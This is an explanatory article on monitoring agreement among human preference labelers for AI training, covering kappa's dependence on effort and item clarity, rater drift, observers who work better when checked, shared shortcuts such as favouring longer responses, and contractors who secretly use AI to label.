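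Exam boards have studied such effects closely. When they reuse an essay question, they often have current examiners rescore a selection of old answers to check whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient. The American testing organization ETS calls this trend scoring. The old scores count as the first labeler's ratings, so the mix of scores in the selection affects kappa.

*Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which examiners score answers 0 or 1 and their scoring behavior doesn't change over time. On a second reading, they give the same score again to 90 percent of the answers that first received a 1 and 60 percent of those that first received a 0. In the original scoring, 80 percent of answers received a 1. With that mix, kappa is 0.50 and raw agreement is 0.84. If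 old answers are selected for rereading so that 90 percent of them have a 1, kappa falls to 0.41 while raw agreement rises to 0.87. If 70 percent have a 1, kappa rises to 0.525 while raw agreement falls to 0.81.

Tests for a change in strictness have a related weakness. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated sets of 50 to 1,000 old answers, many of the sets with no real drift. The usual paired test reports drift far too often when a set contains more extreme scores at one end than the exam did. This can happen when exam boards choose equal numbers of answers at each score level, as they often do to get enough of the rare scores. An extreme score is probably due partly to luck, so a second examiner will tend to give a score closer to the middle. When one end is overrepresented, these shifts no longer cancel out.

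The remedy requires a second score from the original marking period. The analyst takes answers that first received, for example, a 3, and compares the second scores they got at the time with the scores such answers get now. The analyst repeats this for every score level and combines the results. With this method, the false alarm rate averaged about 2 percent or less, regardless of how the old answers had been selected.

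Randomizing the order of the responses mostly prevents this problem for choices between A and B, but not for harm flags or absolute scores. If a developer fills an anchor set with harmful responses because they are rare and important, its kappa isn't comparable to the kappa for ordinary work.

### Drift among examiners

Testing researchers also track each examiner's severity separately, usually with a many-facet Rasch model. It treats a score as the combined result of several influences:

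log odds of a score over the one below it = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − examiner's severity − difficulty of that step on the scale

The analyst estimates all these quantities together from the scores, so an examiner who happened to get weak candidates doesn't appear severe because of it. Not every examiner has to see every candidate, as long as enough examiners share candidates to connect the data. To study drift, researchers give each examiner a separate severity for every period, as Uto (2022) explains in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. Because examiners who drift tend to do so gradually, Uto's own version links each period's severity to the previous one, which makes the estimates more accurate.

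Lunz (2007), in *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, applied the basic model to three annual rounds of a medical oral exam, comparing 115 examiners who took part in at least two. The examiners differed widely in severity, despite training and a standardized exam. In the first year, their severities ranged from −1.78 to 1.55 on the model's logarithmic scale, so for the same candidate and task, the odds of receiving the higher of two neighboring scores were about 28 times greater with the most lenient examiner than with the most severe. Yet only one of the 115 changed significantly in severity between years.

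This is good evidence that severity can be a stable personal trait, but it doesn't rule out drift. At the 95 percent confidence level Lunz used, chance should have produced about six significant changes among 115 stable examiners. She found only one, which suggests that the test was too cautious and could have missed modest changes. She also set the center of the scale to zero each year, and the candidates were different every time. If all the examiners had become more lenient together, the analysis would have attributed the higher scores to better candidates.

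Longer studies have found more change in how examiners rate. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, analyzed a Finnish speaking exam from 2009 to 2019, with 104 examiners and 59,899 candidates, and found that the examiners as a group became somewhat more lenient. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual examiners' severity and consistency changed from year to year, less when the same people returned and more after an influx of newcomers. This matters for preference labeling, where a whole team may turn over between contracts.

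Drift can also bring people closer together. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated essay examiners' severity in five successive periods and found that they moved toward the group's average. Their agreement could have risen as a result, whether or not the average was the right standard. (Drift that leaves agreement intact is a separate problem for anyone who relies on kappa.)

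The practical damage from drift varies. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's account of its own research, puts the cumulative effect at less than one point on tests whose scales span more than 400 points. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* reports that adjustments for rater severity, estimated once on an American medical licensing exam, could lose much of their value within months, and that some eventually did more harm than good. A developer who estimates a correction for each labeler in January would have to re-estimate it before using it in June.

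Severity applies directly to harm flags and to scores for single responses, where one labeler can be stricter than another. When a labeler chooses between two responses, neither choice is stricter, so the nearest equivalents are the labeler's tendencies to call a tie or to favor the longer response. A developer could estimate these for each labeler and period much as it would estimate severity.

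## What can make kappa fall

When kappa falls on a control chart, the labelers may have become less careful or the pairs may have become harder. A small model shows how large each effect can be.

### Effort and clarity

Liu and colleagues assume that a labeler judges some share of the preference pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. That share is the labeler's effort, written as the Greek letter eta (η). For each pair, *p* is the probability that a careful labeler prefers the first response. A coin flip picks the first response half the time, so

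probability of choosing the first response = η × *p* + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η × (*p* − 1/2)

Liu and colleagues use this to calculate how often a labeler will match an expert who judges every pair carefully. The same steps work for two labelers if the second one, with an effort of their own, takes the expert's place. They match when both choose the first response or both choose the second. If they work independently, with efforts η₁ and η₂, then

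probability of a match = 1/2 + 2 × η₁ × η₂ × (*p* − 1/2)²

Raw agreement is the average of this over all pairs. If the developer randomizes the order of the responses and offers no tie button, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice raw agreement minus one. Therefore

kappa = η₁ × η₂ × the average of 4 × (*p* − 1/2)²

The last factor is item clarity. It is 0 if careful people would split evenly on every pair, and 1 if they would all choose the same response. The table gives kappa when every pair has the same *p* and both labelers have the same effort:

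| *p* | Effort 1.00 | Effort 0.95 | Effort 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The column for perfect effort shows the maximum kappa. If four in five careful people would choose the same response in each pair, two labelers who never lose concentration will have a kappa of only 0.36. To reach the 0.6 that some buyers expect from vendors, about 89 in 100 careful people would have to choose the same response in each pair.

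Liu and colleagues give 0.95 as an example target for effort and 0.80 as an example of a level that triggers a penalty. With *p* at 0.80, a drop in effort from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers kappa from 0.32 to 0.23. Kappa falls by the same amount if effort stays at 0.95 and *p* slips from 0.80 to about 0.75. A developer who has only the two kappas can't tell whether labelers are guessing four times as often or the responses in each pair are slightly closer in quality.

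Real pairs vary in clarity, and a few very clear pairs raise kappa a lot because the formula averages squares. If *p* is 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.65 for the other half, its average is still 0.80, but kappa's ceiling is 0.45 instead of 0.36.

### How clear real pairs are

Liu and colleagues estimated *p* for four preference datasets. Most pairs were close to an even split in PKU, a dataset from Peking University, while most had a clear winner in Skywork, a dataset for training reward models. Equally careful labelers would therefore have a much lower kappa on PKU. Liu and colleagues made the estimates with preference models they had adjusted to match each dataset's labels, so if some of the labelers were guessing, the pairs will look less clear than they are.

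Some of the published examples of unclear pairs are easy to recognize as unclear. In one, two responses from the first HelpSteer dataset answer the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both begin with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopies, and end with the variety of beds sold today. It is hard to say why a careful labeler should prefer either one.

People can also disagree with their own earlier judgments when two responses are close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare responses and then repeat 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 73.9 percent of the pairs they had first labeled "much better", but in only 58.6 percent of those they had labeled "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the direction the model would predict if *p* partly reflects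 individual indecision.

### Better models and shared sources

As language models improve, the responses in a pair can become closer in quality, which can make labelers agree less often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports from six AI research tools, with two experts judging each comparison. The experts agreed on 73.1 percent of comparisons between the best and worst tools. They agreed on 55.3 percent of comparisons between the two best tools, about the same as the 55.0 percent across all six.

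The experts and instructions were the same throughout, so the closeness of the reports is a natural explanation. But the 600 comparisons covered 15 combinations of tools, or about 40 comparisons each, and a gap of 18 points is within the margin of error for samples that small. (The experts could also declare ties, and a tie from only one of them counted as a disagreement, so these percentages can't be converted into kappas with the formula above.)

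In OpenAI's summarization project, the researchers' agreement also depended on where the summaries came from. It ranged from 65 percent for two summaries from a single model trained by reinforcement learning to 80 percent for a model's summary and one written by a person. If the two labels are equally common, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60. Two responses from one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so neither is likely to be much better. Kappa should therefore fall when a developer switches from comparing an old model with a new one to comparing two responses from the new one.

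To check for this, the developer can calculate kappa separately for each combination of source models. If kappa is stable within each combination, the overall fall came from a change in the mix. Combinations that include a new model have no earlier kappa for comparison, so the developer has to keep at least one old combination in the labeling work. OpenAI's researchers did this in most batches by including comparisons between the same early model and human-written summaries. They tracked how often labelers preferred one source to the other, which requires only one label per comparison, and found little change.

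Very low agreement is especially hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 0.63 if the students read every story carefully, or about 0.76 if they guessed on half the pairs.

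The paper attributes the disagreement to differences in taste and a narrow gap in quality, based on completion times, a survey and a test of how much the results depended on any one student. The students' individual totals support part of this conclusion. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80 percent of 60 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. That student was responding to something in the stories, though it may have been superficial.

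### Harder prompts

Kappa can also fall because users' requests shift toward topics on which labelers agree less. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.41 on 5,651 pairs of research reports, with each pair judged by three experts. By topic, kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts.

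Under the model, overall kappa is the average of the topics' kappas, weighted by each topic's share of the pairs. If a dataset contained only those two topics and the share of arts prompts rose from 20 to 80 percent, kappa would fall from 0.47 to 0.38 without any change in the experts' work. A breakdown by topic would reveal this. It would be more convincing if the same experts judged every topic, because otherwise a difference between topics may be a difference between groups of experts.

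A prompt can be hard because opinions differ or because the labelers don't know enough. Pharmacists might all choose the same answer to a question about drug doses, while careful people without training split almost evenly. In the model, both kinds of difficulty count as low clarity, because *p* depends on who is judging. But a developer can fix the lack of knowledge by hiring pharmacists.

### Changed instructions

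New instructions change what a careful labeler should prefer. They may be clearer than the old ones if they replace a vague rule with a precise one, or less clear if they add a goal that conflicts with an existing one, such as brevity when labelers are already asked to reward completeness. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task among the possible causes of low agreement, but the effect of wording is hard to isolate. For example, Nvidia's kappas for HelpSteer2 rose after it clarified its guidelines, but it was also filtering the labels at the time.

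Kappa can fall while labelers switch to new instructions, even if these are as clear as the old ones. Suppose that *p* is 0.80 in favor of one response under both versions, but the new version reverses the favorite in a quarter of the pairs. Two labelers with an effort of 0.95 who follow the same version will have a kappa of 0.32. If they follow different versions, they will tend to disagree on the reversed pairs, and kappa will be 0.16. Once half the workforce has switched, randomly matched labelers will average 0.24, almost exactly what careless work would produce. Kappa will return to 0.32 when the other half has switched.

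The developer can identify this problem by recording which version each labeler was following and calculating kappa within and between versions. If agreement is high within each version but low between them, the two versions conflict. The developer must then decide what to do with the older labels, because a reward model trained on both sets will learn from contradictory choices.

### New labelers

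Newcomers may be less careful than experienced colleagues, or equally careful but apply a different standard. A breakdown by date of hire can distinguish these cases if the developer assigns pairs to everyone at random, so that clarity is the same for all groups. With the numbers used so far, it would look like this:

| Newcomers | Veterans with veterans | Veterans with newcomers | Newcomers with newcomers |
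|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard, effort of 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Different standard, effort of 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

If the newcomers differ from the veterans only in being less careful, dividing the second kappa by the first gives their effort as a share of the veterans' effort, here 0.84. Clarity cancels out of the ratio, so the developer doesn't need to know it. In the second row, newcomers agree with one another as often as veterans do, which rules out guessing. The newcomers may have been trained differently, or the veterans may have developed a habit that isn't in the instructions.

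Even experts with the same instructions can use different standards. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with the same expert's scores for separate qualities. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Each comparison used at most ten questions, so the individual profiles are rough. Still, replacing one of these experts with the other could change kappa even if effort stayed the same.

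All three kappas in each row need hundreds of shared pairs, and a small group of newcomers may take weeks to label that many. Until then, a developer can check whether the veterans' agreement with one another has changed. If it hasn't, the fall in kappa probably came from the newcomers.

### Separating effort from clarity

The clarity of an anchor set stays fixed as long as the pairs, the instructions and the kind of people judging them stay the same. A fall in kappa on the anchor set then reflects lower effort, while a fall only on fresh pairs reflects lower clarity. If both fall, the developer can estimate how much each cause contributed. For example, if kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.34 on the anchor set and from 0.32 to 0.19 on fresh pairs, the anchor set keeps 85 percent of its former kappa and fresh pairs keep 59 percent. Dividing 0.59 by 0.85 gives about 0.70, so lower effort reduced kappa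 on fresh pairs by 15 percent, and lower clarity reduced what remained by 30 percent.

These figures are less precise than they look. Even with 1,000 independent pairs behind each anchor kappa, the 85 percent could plausibly be anything from about 66 to 104 percent. The calculation can show which cause is probably larger, but it can't show whether one person has been guessing. (Checking individual labelers takes other methods and many more labels for each person.)

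Records of how labelers read may also help explain why they disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that labelers who agreed were more likely to have reread the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have switched between the two responses at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision. If so, a disagreement after repeated switching would suggest a close pair, while one after a single quick pass might suggest carelessness. These are average tendencies, and a labeler who knows about the tracking could easily scroll up and down without reading.

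### When carelessness is not a coin flip

The model assumes that labelers are equally likely to be careless on every pair, a simplification that Liu and colleagues make explicitly. This assumption has a large effect on kappa. Suppose two labelers each guess on 20 percent of all pairs in the earlier mixture, where half the pairs have *p* at 0.95 and half at 0.65. Kappa is 0.29 if they guess equally often on both kinds, 0.19 if they guess only on the clear pairs, and 0.42 if they guess only on the close ones, which is just below the ceiling of 0.45. A tired labeler who guesses whenever a choice is difficult will therefore hardly affect kappa, but one who guesses instead of reading long responses that differ clearly in quality will lower it sharply.

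The model also assumes that two labelers choose independently for a given pair of responses. Labelers who discuss their answers or have similar tastes will agree more often than it predicts. Unbalanced labels or a tie button change chance agreement, so kappa is no longer a simple product of effort and clarity.

Careless labelers may always click on response A, for example, instead of guessing at random. This makes little difference to kappa if the developer randomizes the order of the responses. With *p* at 0.80 and effort at 0.80, two labelers who see the responses in the same order and click on A whenever they stop paying attention will have a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.23 if they guessed at random. The habit is also easy to see in the label distribution, because each labeler will choose A 60 percent of the time.

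A shared shortcut based on the content is harder to notice. If both labelers choose the longer response whenever they are careless, they always agree on pairs where neither is paying attention. When length is unrelated to what careful people prefer, kappa falls only to 0.27. If the longer response is also the more popular one in 70 percent of the pairs, careless choices often match careful ones too, and kappa is 0.35 whether effort is 0.95 or 0.80.

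## How labels can get worse while agreement holds

Suppose two labelers judge preference pairs in which one response really is better, and each picks it 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they match on 68 percent of the pairs, so kappa is 0.36. Then both stop reading and choose the longer response, which is the better one in 70 percent of the pairs. They now match every time, so kappa rises to 1 even though accuracy has fallen to 70 percent. A developer watching a control chart of kappa would see only an improvement.

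A switch this complete is unlikely, so in the table below each labeler judges only some pairs by length and reads the rest as carefully as before. The two labelers decide independently which pairs to judge by length, and their mistakes on the other pairs are unrelated to length.

| Pairs judged by length | Accuracy | Kappa | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.36 | 62% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 0.36 | 71.5% |
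| 50% | 75% | 0.46 | 81% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.68 | 90.5% |
| All | 70% | 1.00 | 100% |

In the second row, the labels are less accurate but kappa is unchanged. When one labeler reads the responses and the other judges by length, they agree on only 62 percent of the pairs, which offsets the perfect agreement on pairs where both judge by length. As labelers use this shortcut more often, kappa rises while accuracy keeps falling.

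The last column can be computed from one label per pair, and it changes from the start. With about 380 labels in each period, a developer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 62 to 71.5 percent. An anchor set is the best place to measure this, because on fresh pairs the longer responses may have become better. But the developer has to suspect length first, and won't be tracking the right measure if labelers have settled on some other cue.

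Buying more labels for each pair doesn't help either if the labelers all judge by length. They make the same mistakes, so a majority vote of three is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one labeler alone. A majority vote of three careful labelers is right about 90 percent of the time, because their mistakes rarely coincide.

Shared drift occurs when several labelers change in the same direction, which leaves their agreement intact. Psychologists who study behavior by watching people call it consensual observer drift. They ran experiments on it and related problems in the 1970s, and they could compare observers with a standard as well as with one another, which developers usually can't do.

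### Observers who drifted in pairs

The observers in these experiments watched people, often children, and recorded their behavior in categories such as hugging, crying or yelling. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes a laboratory experiment in which observers worked in pairs. The researchers measured how well partners agreed and how well each observer matched standard records. Some observers learned both scores, some learned only how well they agreed with their partner, and the rest received no feedback.

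| Feedback | Agreement between partners | Match with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Rose | Rose |
| Agreement only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

The middle row shows shared drift. Partners who learn that they disagree can recheck what the code requires or simply move toward each other's ratings, and either will improve their agreement score. A researcher who measured only agreement would have seen the first two groups improve and had no reason to worry about the second.

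Observers in all three groups also agreed more with their own partner than with people in other pairs, apparently because each pair had developed its own habits, even without feedback. Developers can look for the same pattern by sending some of the overlap set to labelers on different teams or at different vendors. Suppose one team always picks the longer response and another always picks the one with more bullet points. If each cue is right 70 percent of the time and the two are otherwise unrelated, kappa will be 1 within each team and 0.16 between them. This check would not detect a habit that every team shares.

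### Better work on inspection days

Agreement can also look too good because people work differently when they know someone is checking. In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) measured the same observers' accuracy when they knew he was checking it and when they thought he couldn't. Every observer's accuracy dropped markedly, with an average fall of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checks.

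Reid's observers typically had only six hours of training on a code of 33 categories, so they may not have learned it properly. But Romanczyk and three colleagues soon found an even larger drop among observers who had at least three months' experience and used a code of nine categories.

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested whether expecting a check would prevent the drop. They trained 18 students to record the behavior of mothers and children on videotape until the students matched the standard records at least 70 percent of the time for two days in a row. They then told six students that their later work would not be checked, six that a random fifth of it would be checked, and six that it would be checked only on days announced in advance. In fact, the researchers compared every student's work with the standard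 every day.

Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, tried something similar with students observing preschool children at play. They told one pair of students that they would watch different children from then on, so their records could not be compared. In fact, both watched the same child for the last 15 minutes of each day. Two other pairs knew that checks would continue, but only on announced days.

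| Experiment | Measure | Known checks | Secret checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taplin and Reid, 18 observers | Match with the standard | 81% on the last day of training | 65% on the next day |
| Reid and DeMaster, one pair expecting no checks | Agreement between partners | 82% on the last day of training | 27% on the next day, then 23–42% |
| Reid and DeMaster, two pairs expecting announced checks | Agreement between partners | 76% and 72% on announced days | 57–66% on other days |

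The drop right after training has several possible explanations besides the lack of supervision. The observers stopped receiving coaching and feedback at the same moment. They also finished training only after two good days, some of which were probably lucky. And all of Taplin and Reid's observers watched the tape in the same order, so harder scenes could have come later. (The observers did do worse on more complex scenes, with a correlation of −0.52.)

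None of this explains why work improved again on days with announced checks. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, the students who expected announced checks did significantly better on the two check days than on the days around them. The other students watched the same scenes on the same days and showed no significant rise. Reid and DeMaster's study produced similar evidence by accident. On the seventh day of secret checks, the four observers who expected announced ones attended a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier experiment and its deception. Their agreement that day was close to the level required in training, but it fell again the next day.

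The threat of random checks did not detectably change the size of the drop Taplin and Reid found. But each group had only six students, so this is weak evidence that such threats don't work. The students also had less at stake than a contractor whose next project depends on the result of a check.

These experiments are relevant to how a developer collects an overlap set, although their participants were not judging chatbot responses. If labelers can recognize the pairs that go to two people, perhaps because those pairs arrive in a separate calibration batch, kappa describes only their work on those pairs. If they also put more effort into them, the reported kappa will be too high for the rest of their work. In the earlier example, efforts of 0.95 and 0.80 gave kappas of 0.32 and 0.23, and here the developer would see only the 0.32. A vendor's paid pilot has the same weakness, since the vendor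 knows that the buyer is checking its work.

Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, reviewed this research and concluded that an agreement figure should be trusted only once the researcher has removed the biases that can distort it, regardless of the formula used. These biases include observers' reactions to being checked, their drift, their expectations and the feedback they receive. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't remove any of these biases.

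### Shortcuts that everyone can see

A shortcut produces agreement only if it leads different labelers to the same response. Always choosing the response on the left won't do this if the developer shuffles the order separately for each labeler, because two people with that habit will then match on only about half the pairs. Length, headings, bullet points and a confident tone can produce agreement because they are part of the response, so every labeler sees them. They are also quicker to notice than a factual error.

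There is some direct evidence that preference labels contain a shared lean of this kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's stated views. Some of those responses will also have been better, since users are sometimes right. The finding is about the data as a whole, so it doesn't establish that labelers leaned further this way over time.

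Working conditions give labelers a reason to use shortcuts. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. Some also had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union represents the interests of such workers, and the survey covers many kinds of data work. It is evidence of pressure on labelers, but does not show how they respond to that pressure when comparing two long answers.

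If a deadline tightens for all labelers at once, they are likely to start skimming at about the same time, and they will notice similar things as they skim. This is the main reason to expect shared drift in preference labeling, even among people who have never met.

### Rewards for agreeing

A developer who pays or keeps labelers according to their agreement gives them a reason to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. If 60 in 100 careful people would choose the first of two poems, a labeler who prefers the second will match a randomly chosen colleague 40 percent of the time by saying so and 60 percent by choosing the first. If all the labelers reason this way and guess the majority correctly, they will agree on every such pair. Kappa on these pairs will rise from 0.04 to 1, and the data will show a unanimous preference where 40 people in 100 would have disagreed.

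Labelers rarely know what the majority thinks, but any rule they all follow will earn them the full reward. "Choose the longer one" is easier to guess and apply than "choose the one that most people would find more helpful", so an incentive meant to discourage careless work can encourage the shortcut in the first example.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk and colleagues showed that observers adapt to whoever is checking them. Two assessors each used their own version of the observation code, and the observers knew that one of them was measuring agreement. They agreed more with that assessor than with the other, so they had evidently adjusted their standards to match. Agreement was substantially lower when the observers didn't know about the checks. A preference labeler who learns that a reviewer likes short answers could adjust in the same way, and would then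 look more reliable to that reviewer.

Developers do create such incentives, for example through the removals in OpenAI's summarization project and HelpSteer2. Contractors on a project described by Bianet worried openly that one poorly rated task could end their contract, although it isn't clear that those ratings measured agreement.

The claim that preference labelers respond by guessing the majority is an inference from these incentives and the observer experiments. A developer could test it by telling a random half of new labelers that their agreement with colleagues affects their pay, and comparing how often the two halves choose the longer response. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the pay rule changed their behavior.

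Using agreement scores privately, to decide whose labels to read, would be safer than publishing them. Keeping them private removes some of the incentive to maximize agreement, but also some useful feedback, since labelers who see where they disagreed can correct a misreading of the instructions. Such feedback is safer with a reference point outside the group, such as the choices of the people who wrote the instructions. The standard records were that reference point for the observers who improved on both measures.

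### Discussion among labelers

Discussion raises agreement in preference data, as it does elsewhere, and the increase was sharp among OpenAI's researchers. Some of that increase may have come from people pointing out each other's mistakes. But agreement would also rise if the less confident person gave way, and the agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

Discussion can make a set of labels less useful even if the individual labels are as accurate as before. If the three careful labelers from the opening example discuss each item before labeling it, and always adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, each is still right 80 percent of the time. But their majority vote is now also right only 80 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. The developer has paid three people for one person's judgment, yet kappa is 1 because the labelers always agree.

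Labelers on large projects can often confer. On the project that Bianet describes, all communication ran through Slack, where team leads rarely answered requests to clarify the changing guidelines. Labelers who get no answer may well work out an interpretation among themselves. That can be a sensible response to bad instructions, but the interpretation may be wrong, and kappa will rise as more labelers adopt it.

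Labelers can still discuss the pairs in the overlap set if the developer collects their labels first, calculates kappa from those labels, and saves any later revisions separately. An expert who hasn't seen the original or revised labels can then judge a sample of the revised pairs to check whether the discussion corrected mistakes or only produced consensus.

### The same AI tools

Labelers who hand their work to an AI system may agree because they are all submitting one system's opinion. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors working on OpenAI projects. One document put the workforce on some projects above 10,000. All three contractors said the rules forbid reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI. Two said people had lost their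 work for using it. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught."

One of the three admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the employer of two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

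These accounts are good evidence that some people who train OpenAI's models use AI to do it. We can't tell from them how many do, or what share of those people were choosing between responses rather than writing critiques or doing other tasks. In a workforce of thousands, "tons" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent.

The people caught using AI are also unlikely to be representative of everyone who uses it. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work that someone finishes very quickly. They are not allowed to use detection software, which the guidelines call unreliable, or to tell a contractor what made them suspicious. The first two clues appear only in written work, so a labeler who just picks between responses can copy an AI's choice, wait a minute before clicking, and leave a reviewer with almost nothing to notice.

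Kappa is unlikely to expose them either. Suppose that some labelers ask the same AI system about every pair, that it always gives the same answer, and that it is right 80 percent of the time, like a careful labeler. Its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. An AI user and a careful labeler will then match on 68 percent of pairs, just as two careful labelers do, while two AI users will match on all of them:

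| Labelers who use the AI | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| All | 1.00 |

If a fifth of the labelers used the AI, kappa would rise, which developers would welcome, but the rise would be far too small to see in an overlap set of 200 pairs a week. The true rise would probably be even smaller, because real systems vary their answers with the wording of the request and labelers may use different systems.

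By assumption, each label in this example is as accurate as before, and on questions of fact an AI may be more accurate than a hurried contractor. But when the responses differ in taste or tact, the developer is paying to learn what people prefer and gets an AI's preferences instead. Labelers who rely on the AI also miss the same errors it does, so a vote among them can't correct those errors.

Agreement that is too high may be the best sign of copying. In the example, two independent labelers would match on 30 shared pairs in a row about one time in 100,000. Even in a workforce of 40, which has 780 possible pairings of labelers, such a streak is rare enough to justify a closer look, unless the shared pairs are unusually easy. It would be equally good evidence that labelers are conferring or sharing a shortcut. Developers who examine only the lowest kappas will miss all of these labelers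 and may even reward them.

Kappa is much better at detecting a labeler who misbehaves alone. Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst response. A labeler who always tried to pick the worse response, and identified it 80 percent of the time, would have a kappa of −0.36 with careful colleagues, which a few dozen shared pairs would be enough to reveal. But two such labelers would have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, the same as two careful labelers. If most of a workforce behaved this way, the careful minority would disagree with most of their colleagues and appear to be the unreliable ones.

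### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of shared drift, which can arise without shortcuts, incentives or contact between labelers. They suggest that working for a long time under stressful or distressing conditions may change which responses people prefer. They call a person's current condition, including mood, attention and the ability to regulate emotion, the "rater state", and a lasting change in it during the work a "rater state shift". The shift becomes a "confound" when the recorded choice reflects the labeler's state instead of a stable judgment of the two responses.

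They start with the probability that a labeler in a particular state will prefer the first response in a given pair. The labels as a whole reflect the average of these probabilities, weighted by how common each state is. If states vary at random around a person's normal condition, their effects resemble ordinary noise, and collecting more labels reduces them. But if most of the workforce is in the same altered state for months, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the altered preference.

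Suppose a user describes a painful breakup, and one response gives practical advice while the other offers intense reassurance. Suppose also that 65 percent of rested labelers would prefer the advice, but only 35 percent of exhausted ones would. If exhausted labelers supply 70 percent of the labels, the advice will win only 44 percent of the time. The reassurance will therefore win overall, and buying more labels from the same mix of labelers won't change that.

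Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that standard agreement checks would not remove such a bias if labelers share it. The model of effort and clarity supports them in this case. Kappa depends on how far preferences are from an even split, not on which response is ahead, so it is 0.09 whether everyone is rested or everyone is exhausted. But if half the labelers were rested and half exhausted, kappa would fall to zero. A shift that reaches labelers at different times could therefore lower kappa temporarily, even though kappa would look normal at the end.

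This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present five predictions, a procedure for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no test on preference labelers. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from people who compare responses. Strain might carry over when the same workers move between these tasks. Researchers still have to show that it changes which responses labelers prefer, and that it does so in the same direction for most of them.

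The audit they propose looks for signs in the finished models, such as responses that offer strong emotional validation very early. These signs would be weak evidence about the labelers' state, because a developer may have asked for a warmer style, and labelers may like that style whatever state they are in. A more direct test would give the same labelers the same kinds of pairs, in random order, early and late in a shift or before and after a period of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often include timestamps but identify the labeler less reliably, and usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or what the person had read beforehand. Vendors are better placed than outside researchers to run this test, since many already track their contractors' time.

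## Disagreement that is not error

When two labelers choose different responses, one may have made a mistake, they may have different tastes, or one may have had no preference and clicked on something because the interface required a choice. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open problems of preference data, but developers have to act on some answer. They can reduce noise or average it out, but a label with no preference behind it gives them nothing to average or preserve. If the disagreement comes from taste or values, removing it changes whose preferences the model learns.

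### The case for noise

Developers write instructions to keep labelers from applying their own personal standards, so a label that goes against the instructions is wrong, even if it is sincere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such label noise from ambiguity, where several responses are valid. For example, a detailed answer may suit one user and be too long for another. Treating disagreement as noise means attributing most low agreement to mistakes.

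Two results from OpenAI's summarization project fit the view that labelers disagreed because of mistakes rather than taste. After discussion, the researchers agreed almost completely, which would be surprising if their tastes had differed, unless some gave in to the others. Majority votes were also more reliable than single labels, as expected if labelers' mistakes are partly independent.

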